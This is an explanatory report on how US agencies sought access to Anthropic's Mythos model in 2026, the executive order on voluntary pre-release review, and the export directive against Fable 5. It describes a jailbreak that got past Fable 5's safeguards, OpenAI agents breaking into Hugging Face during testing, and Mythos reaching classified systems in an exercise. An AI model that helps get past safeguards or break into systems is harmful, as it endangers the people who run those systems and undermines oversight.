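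Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If he was right, the decision to withhold the model was partly an arrangement with the government. Anthropic had presented the decision as its own and mentioned no such agreement. Hassett may only have been giving the administration some credit for a choice the company had already made, but he was a senior official describing a condition on the release of a commercial product, and he cited no law or document for it.

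### The requests and the budget office's e-mail

The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, wanted to use Mythos to look for flaws in the department's software and hoped to have it within days, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The claim comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg on 14 April. Semafor also reported the Treasury's interest, and later reports described the department negotiating for access, so it probably did make the request, though nobody has published it.

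The evidence that the Energy Department requested the model is much weaker. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an unnamed administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and gave Energy as an example because it worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. The official was arguing about what Energy ought to want, so the remark does not show that anyone at the department asked for the model.

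The best-documented step is an e-mail that Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, sent to technology and cybersecurity chiefs at the Cabinet departments on 14 April, with the subject line "Mythos Model Access". Barbaccia, who works at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), wrote that his office was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told them to expect more information in the coming weeks, but gave no timetable and did not promise access.

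Bloomberg, which obtained the e-mail first, took it as a sign that the government was preparing to give agencies a version of the model. Three days later an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, a federal technology news service, that the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way. Nextgov/FCW's reporters had also seen the e-mail (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). The e-mail and the denial don't strictly conflict, since an office can discuss safeguards without starting a formal process. But a department's technology chief who read the e-mail on Tuesday and the denial on Friday could hardly have known whether to prepare for the model.

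Neither news report explains "modified". Barbaccia may have meant a version that refused to write working attacks, or the same model with tighter controls around it. The difference would have mattered to the agencies, because defenders often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

### Use by the NSA and the Pentagon

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, apparently already had the model. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the agency was using it, one of whom said that others in the Defense Department were too. One source also placed the NSA among the organisations that Anthropic had not named. The agency did not respond, and Axios could not establish what it was using the model for. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s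 Mythos a National Security Moment*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reporting, says the NSA was looking for flaws in Microsoft software. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and could look for the same flaws itself, so any that the NSA kept to itself might not have stayed secret for long.

A named official, Emil Michael, confirmed this on 12 May, although he had written the memo describing Anthropic as "a hostile party". He told a conference in Washington that Mythos was a "national security moment". Stone, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the Pentagon was deploying the model to find and patch flaws across the government. Michael's words, as MeriTalk quotes them, are less definite. He said that agencies would use Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities, and also that they were "using them to figure out what they can do", which is closer to testing than to deployment. He also insisted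 that Anthropic would not be a vendor to his department, and put the cyber models in a separate category.

Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) points out that military and intelligence hackers could use such models to speed up their offensive operations, but no source cited here reports that they have. Michael did not mention using Mythos to attack anyone.

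The most dramatic claim about government use is also second-hand. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said he had heard from NSA head Joshua Rudd that Mythos had got into nearly all of the country's classified systems within hours. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models before release. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes the break-in as part of a controlled exercise, and Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces how social media users stripped the remark of its context. Even if Warner repeated Rudd's words exactly, the significance of the result depends heavily on where the model started, because a model that begins with a user account inside a classified network has a far easier job than one that must break in from outside.

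The table shows how good the evidence is for each agency. It includes two that matter less in the next pages: CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, banks and power plants.

| Agency | Reported position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office | Considering a modified version, April | An e-mail that two outlets saw; a spokesperson's denial of any policy change (Nextgov/FCW) |
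| Treasury | Seeking access, April | Unnamed sources (PYMNTS, Semafor) |
| Energy | Interested, April | One unnamed official's remark (Axios) |
| NSA | Using the model, April | Two unnamed sources (Axios); Warner's second-hand account, June |
| Pentagon | Finding and patching flaws, May | Michael, speaking publicly (Stone, MeriTalk) |
| CAISI | Testing the model, April | Press reports without a named source (Axios) |
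| CISA | No access in April; full access by mid-June | Two unnamed sources each time (Axios, Defense One) |

### The meeting of 17 April

On 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Bessent at the White House. Both sides confirmed the meeting and called it productive. The White House said the meeting was introductory and covered "shared approaches and protocols" for handling the technology as it grows. Anthropic said they discussed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety. Neither statement announced a decision. An unnamed Trump adviser said in Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) that the quarrel had reached Wiles because everyone was complaining about it and she wanted to "hear Dario out".

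Less than two weeks later, unnamed sources told Axios that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and adopt Mythos. Officials were reviewing possible wording with companies in meetings that participants called "table reads". One source said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in" (Axios, *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026). The White House replied that any policy would come from the president and that everything else was "pure speculation".

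The draft followed the meeting but was not necessarily the result of Amodei's persuasion. Lin's injunction had already freed civilian agencies to use Anthropic's products. Barbaccia sent his e-mail three days before the meeting, and Axios reported on negotiations over access the day before. The administration may have invited Amodei because it already wanted the model.

Relations did not improve everywhere afterwards. At the end of April, Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. The Pentagon made agreements with eight technology companies, but not Anthropic, for AI on its classified networks. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that when one agency makes policy through a contract, others look for exemptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation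 by the Pentagon". This explanation doesn't require the meeting to have persuaded anyone, and it fits the dates better than a sudden change of heart on 17 April, though the meeting may well have made the exemptions easier to arrange.

### The objection to 70 more organisations

Some officials opposed giving more companies access to the model while others were seeking it for federal agencies. Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An administration official anonymously confirmed the objection to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The objection is fairly well established because two newsrooms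 reported it from their own sources, though no official confirmed it publicly in writing.

One ground was security, because every organisation that gets the model brings in employees and accounts through which an outsider could reach it. Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission. But a hospital or water company left out of the programme may keep flaws that the model could have found. Delay was also risky, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

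The other reason was computing capacity. Running a model takes specialised chips, and a company has a limited number of them. Scanning a large program takes a lot of computing, because the model has to read a lot of code and try many possible attacks. White House officials feared 70 more organisations doing this would slow down the government's own use. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

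Anthropic's spokesperson answered, "Compute is not a constraint," and said the company was discussing additional members with the government. The reports give no figures for Anthropic's spare capacity or the government's needs, so outsiders can't tell whether compute was short. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, and the administration had a reason to want priority access. But the objection was odd coming from this administration. A customer who needs guaranteed capacity normally contracts for it, and two months earlier Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. The budget office had also just said that it was not giving agencies any access, so the capacity in question must have been for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, or for civilian use that nobody had yet approved.

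These press reports describe the White House as blocking the expansion, but none mentions an order or a law that would have let it do so. Anthropic was in court with one part of the government and hoping to sell to the rest, so it had good reason to listen even to an objection it could legally ignore.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join, more than twice the number the White House had reportedly opposed. The company wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, and that each new member would first have to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It did not say that the government had approved the list. The expansion may have gone ahead because the administration accepted the security requirements, because Anthropic found more chips, or both. Trump signed Executive Order 14409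 on the same day, but the timing is not evidence of a deal between the government and Anthropic.

One account suggests that officials followed individual customers closely. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who, defending the company's record of cooperation, said it had withdrawn Mythos from a global telecommunications company without being threatened with export controls. The source had an interest in making Anthropic look helpful. If the account is true, a customer lost the model through a process with no published rules.

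### Agencies still without guidance

In June, two months after Barbaccia promised more information, many agencies were still waiting for it. Five unnamed people described the problem to Nextgov/FCW, whose report Washington Technology published as *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). Some agency technology chiefs had no instructions on how to use Mythos to scan their networks, and others wanted to know why they could not have it. They blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. One person described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, and said that ONCD was focusing on talks with industry while agencies were "arbitrarily blocked". ONCD did not comment.

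Anthropic filled part of the gap by briefing the technology chiefs in early May. This was useful to people whom nobody else had briefed, but federal buyers were then learning about a product and how much to worry about it from the company that sells it.

*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model but that the agency did not have access in April, when the NSA was reportedly using it. CISA is the civilian agency that banks and power companies look to for advice on cyberattacks. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios could not tell whether the staff losses and proposed cut had slowed CISA's request for the model. CISA got full access in June, a US official told Defense One, but ONCD had still not set clear parameters for using it. The word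 "full" suggests that CISA did not get the modified version mentioned in Barbaccia's e-mail, but the evidence is weak because it rests on one word from an unnamed official.

One of the five people did not see the delay as a disaster, warning that the model was no "magical silver bullet" because an agency still has to check each flaw it finds and decide how to respond. Anthropic agreed that checking and patching had become the slowest steps. An agency that already has many unrepaired flaws therefore gains little from learning about more. The same person said that ONCD had in some cases lobbied for wider access, so the complaints may reflect uneven treatment of agencies more than a policy of excluding them all.

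### A security warning or a way back in

One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". The official added that it was succeeding, and the events of April give that claim some support. Seven weeks after the president banned Anthropic in February, the company was meeting his chief of staff, and the Treasury secretary was urging banks to use its model. Sacks, quoted by Futurism, wrote that people were starting to wonder whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf".

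Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview's capability had a real basis, though the alarm of senior officials is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Bessent and Powell called in the banks on the day of the announcement, and the Bank of Canada met its country's lenders that week, but they may have been reacting largely to what Anthropic had told them. The patches are better evidence, because the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had to fix real flaws in their own code. By Anthropic's count, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Michael had every reason to belittle Anthropic, but he called the model's skill at finding flaws "exquisite". UK AISI's published tests, which did not depend on Anthropic's measurements, also found that Mythos Preview was a marked advance in cyberattack skills.

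That does little to answer the charge about motive. Anthropic could have given an accurate warning and also welcomed the attention it brought. Even the official who complained of fear tactics called the model a weapon and said the government had a duty to evaluate it. Sacks proposed judging the company by whether the threats came true. This is a poor test, because if defenders patch the flaws in time, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm.

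## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

In the spring of 2026, federal agencies sought access to Claude Mythos Preview through private meetings, e-mails and phone calls. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was meant to replace these contacts with a procedure. It lets a developer show the government a model with advanced hacking capabilities shortly before the first outside customers get it. Officials put the working details in a second document, the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which they finished by 1 August and decided not to publish. Outsiders can compare the changes to the order with what the technology industry reportedly wanted, because a draft leaked, but they know the framework only from what participants told reporters.

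### Section 3, step by step

Only section 3 of the order deals with access to unreleased models. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

The first task was to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of standard tests, for the hacking ability of AI models. The NSA director sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, contrasts this with the government's earlier reliance on computing power. A test of ability can catch a small model that is unusually good at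 breaking into computers, which a count of computing operations would miss. But developers can do that count themselves before training starts, and they can't run a secret test. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The order clearly lets the NSA director set the threshold. It is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model, since it only lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assumed that the director would lead those decisions too. He told the Associated Press that this much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was in court with Anthropic at the time.

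The second task was to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. It would let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.
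3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the partners get the model. Several press accounts describe it as a period before public release, which can come much later. Two months passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, for example. The wording is also hard to apply to a developer that skips the partners and sells to everyone at once, or one that never plans to release the model, because there is no date of partner access to count back from.

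Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

### An imagined model in the process

Suppose a company called Northfield has almost finished a model, N-1, that is very good at finding software flaws. Northfield plans to give N-1 to 40 makers of hospital software on 1 October and to sell it to everyone in December.

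In August, Northfield asks the government whether N-1 is covered. Suppose the secret benchmark has 50 break-in exercises and the threshold is 30. N-1 solves 34, so it is a covered frontier model. Officials tell Northfield the result but may keep the threshold secret. If they do, Northfield can't easily predict whether its next model, or a weakened N-1, would be covered.

On 1 September, Northfield gives officials access to N-1. They spend the month looking for flaws in government systems and measuring what an attacker could do with the model. During that time, officials and Northfield also review the list of 40 software makers. Officials object to two of them and suggest adding a group of rural banks. Northfield can accept or dispute these changes.

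If officials are still unhappy on 1 October, section 3 doesn't let them stop the release. They couldn't have made Northfield come to them in August either. They would still have whatever powers other laws give them, including export controls, and Northfield would know that.

### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to see Trump sign the order on Thursday 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that some executives were already flying to Washington, but Cooper and colleagues write that they had already assembled at the White House.

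Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The best-attested intervention came from David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" but still advised the president. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in Gulf News, cites Politico and other outlets for the claim that Sacks called Trump that morning, surprising White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, and that it would slow American companies down.

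Accounts conflict on whether Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, influenced Trump's decision not to sign the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credited them and Sacks with persuading the White House, helped by sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called a similar report false and wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Because the timing is disputed, it is unclear whether the conversations affected the decision.

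The callers may have been urging Trump to do what he already wanted. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The industry was also divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting. Meanwhile, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures were urging Trump to make testing compulsory.

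Susie Wiles revived the order within two weeks, with Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The article relies on two unnamed officials and other people familiar with the talks. In its account, executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were getting more powerful and that it could not put off a policy forever. Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

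### How much the wording changed

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole unsigned draft. The signed version makes one important change to section 3, cutting the longest review period from 90 days to 30. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. The other edits are trivial.

An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with much more than this. The table compares the two texts with what he or the industry reportedly wanted.

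| Reported aim | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter review window | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| A voluntary process | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| No mandatory licensing | Disclaimer in section 3(c) | The same disclaimer, word for word |
| Advanced models only | Models above a classified threshold | The same provision |

Three of the four aims were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Sacks may have won them in earlier rounds, or the source may have given him too much credit. Either way, they can't have resulted from the calls on 21 May. Descriptions of the draft as a much stricter order are also hard to reconcile with its text.

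The evidence for influence over the review window is good. The objection came before the change. New Kerala (2026), relaying a CNN report on 21 May, mentioned a push for about 14 days, and WIRED's sources said that AI companies and Sacks had both warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks then publicly welcomed the shorter window as "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

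No official has explained the cut on the record, however, and there were other reasons to make it. One of Axios' sources had asked whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves. The government may also have lacked the staff for long reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's point that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all of them had needed review, officials would have been examining about six models at once under a 90-day limit, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

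Together, this evidence makes it very likely that industry objections helped shorten the window, but it doesn't show whose objection mattered most. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the companies. That seems right, because 30 days is twice what some had pushed for.

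The change is also smaller than it looks, because both figures are upper limits in a voluntary process. A company could have offered the government a single week under either text. The change reduced the time that officials could request with the president's backing. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, which is roughly the appropriate time for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice.

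Sacks described another concession, which does not appear in the order. He wrote that in his discussions with the White House, people had agreed to apply the order only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to each new version of an existing model. If officials set the secret threshold to match that understanding, this limit could matter more to the companies than the 60 days, and nobody outside could see it.

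### What participants say is in the framework

According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026), Cairncross's office, the ONCD, reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies sent back joint edits. The edits are not public, so readers cannot repeat the comparison that the leaked order allows. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline, and the next day its staff went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" as attending.

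Axios later reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory. The public knows its contents only from the recollections of people, most of whom have a commercial interest in the subject.

The best-attested detail is that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios reported this from several sources, and Politico also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By Axios' account, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source described the government as telling companies "you know what I mean". The separate classified benchmark may contain the exact cyber threshold, but that would not explain what "national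 security risks" covers.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so the framework appears to have narrowed it by exempting open ones. If Northfield planned to publish the weights of N-1, the model would fall outside the framework, even though its hacking score would be the same and Northfield could never take the weights back. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exemption will get harder to defend as open models catch up with closed ones. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer even without the exemption. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the process depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

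During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios did not report whether that environment belongs to the company or the government. This matters because an agency that holds a copy of the weights could in principle keep using the model after the review. The logs would help trace a leak or improper use if someone independent of the reviewers can read them, but the press accounts do not mention such a person.

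Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff, though the phrase could also include government employees. If Nolan is right, Northfield's engineers might have to stop using N-1 to write code for all of September. That would be a substantial burden on the company, which the order does not mention. It would also give the government a small say over how companies use unreleased models internally.

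Officials from several offices will carry out the review. This brings in more expertise, but it also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision and gives more people access to valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the finished product, but it leaves the company little time to fix a serious problem and does not address accidents during development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that involved an unreleased model. According to Axios, the framework includes no process for telling the public about such incidents. The EU's AI Act, by comparison,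 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

More than a month after the meeting, Axios' sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. A White House official replied on 9 September that work with industry to put the framework into practice was continuing. Axios mentioned no revision since August and named no model that had gone through the process. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

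### How voluntary the review is

In a social media post accompanying the order, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. That wording leaves room for oversight of some new models. But the order doesn't require developers to submit anything, and section 3 contains no penalty for refusing.

CSIS notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and doubts that the order changed much in practice. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and got early access to Google's cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, later that month. All this happened before officials had finished the framework.

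The order's disclaimer about licensing only prevents anyone from reading section 3 as permission for a licensing system. It does not prohibit mandatory licensing, although Cooper and colleagues write that the order "explicitly prohibits" it. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials pressed Northfield to submit N-1, the company could not sue them for breaking the order. It would have to base its suit on a statute or constitutional right that they had violated, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

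Campus Technology lists federal purchasing, research funding, classified work, export controls and access to infrastructure programmes as sources of pressure on companies that decline to take part. Purchasing is the most obvious source. In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth had already shown that a department could respond to a disagreement over terms with a ban that affected the company's other customers. No agency is known to have made participation in the framework a condition of a contract, but the companies best able to build covered models include some of the government's main AI suppliers.

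Export controls are more drastic. Later in June the government used them against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking both off the market, and let them return after working with the company on their security. It did this without a licensing system for AI models. A month of voluntary review looks like a small burden by comparison. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

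Official disfavour is harder to measure. Cooper and colleagues warn that a developer that skips the review could face criticism if its model later harms national security. Its executives would have to explain to Congress, and perhaps to a jury, why they had declined a free review.

There is no documented case of the government punishing a company for declining the review. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms. The company had also been briefing officials about Mythos for months before the export-control directive, so cooperating did not protect it from that directive. The review is legally voluntary, but in practice it is probably voluntary only for the few frontier developers that sell nothing to the government and have little to fear from export controls.

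Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service points out that dangerous models could escape review if big developers do not take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Frazier and Rozenshtein answered the second complaint well when defending the draft in May. They argued that without a written process, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. An unpublished framework provides only part of the benefit of a written process, because a company that has not seen the terms cannot tell when officials depart from them.

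### The objection from smaller developers

Three of the companies that the framework was most likely to cover edited a draft of it together. According to Nolan's report, smaller developers and makers of open models complained that a few dominant firms were shaping American AI policy in private. Their worry was mostly commercial. A hospital choosing between an open model and a closed one that the government has examined may prefer the closed one as "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Semafor reported a related concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

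A White House official responded in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three labs. Forlini's list of attendees partly supports this, though Nolan's source described only a handful of companies in the room. There is also a reasonable case for starting with the three, since very few companies can build a model that would pass the threshold, the order told officials to work with developers, and the people who run such models know best how to store and test them safely. The open developers escaped the review altogether, which some observers told Nolan could help them catch up with the leaders.

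At least one large company with an interest in open models, Nvidia, had staff in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework turned out to exempt open models. This resembles what happened with the 90-day window, but the evidence of company influence is much weaker. Officials had reportedly finished the document by 1 August, and because no earlier draft is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption predates Huang's visit.

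The White House's answer is more convincing for the technical rules than for the rest of the framework. Only frontier developers need to care how the government stores their models, but a process that helps decide which companies get a powerful model first also affects many businesses that will never build one, including competitors of the companies chosen. The smaller developers' fear about a "government-approved" label is more speculative. No account of the framework mentions a certificate or a pass mark, so the label would be a sales claim, although a hospital buyer who couldn't read the framework would have trouble checking it.

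## Government control over who else gets access, June to September 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export law instead, and Anthropic shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By mid-July, officials were reportedly approving which organisations could use both companies' strongest cyber models.

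### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the version for selected cyberdefenders, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Days after their release on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a way of wording requests that gets past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and reported it to Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the report reached the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That same day, Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy had a financial reason not to exaggerate.

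On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

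The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

According to several accounts, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that the figure appears in the complaint of Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued the government. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) also gives the figure and cites Legion. Neither litigant took part in the talks. Anthropic's statement mentioned no deadline, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the order "took effect immediately".

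Herrera and Nolan report that the 90-minute deadline came before the letter, which reconciles these accounts. If so, Anthropic had 90 minutes to avoid the order but no time to prepare for it once it arrived.

### The government's reasons

By Anthropic's account, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Officials then offered two explanations. One was the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the presidential adviser, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to repair or pull the model. The other explanation, unlike the jailbreak, was outside Anthropic's control. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had hardened their defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

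Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which Anthropic left out of its statement on 12 June. All the other models Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If Anthropic's own tests are right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline, because they could get the same help from models that stayed on sale.

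Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That view is awkward for Kessler because the order treated the old safeguards as inadequate, though CAISI may have reached it only after 12 June.

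The jailbreak may not have been the main cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts identify it as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties.

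Officials also complained about how Anthropic behaved that day. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one said the company had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quoted another official calling the controls, which came about a day after Jassy's call, "a last resort".

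### How using a model could count as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods that cross a border and also "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas shows a Brazilian colleague the controlled plans for a jet engine, the law treats her as having sent them to Brazil.

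BIS normally sets export controls by publishing rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement privately and immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

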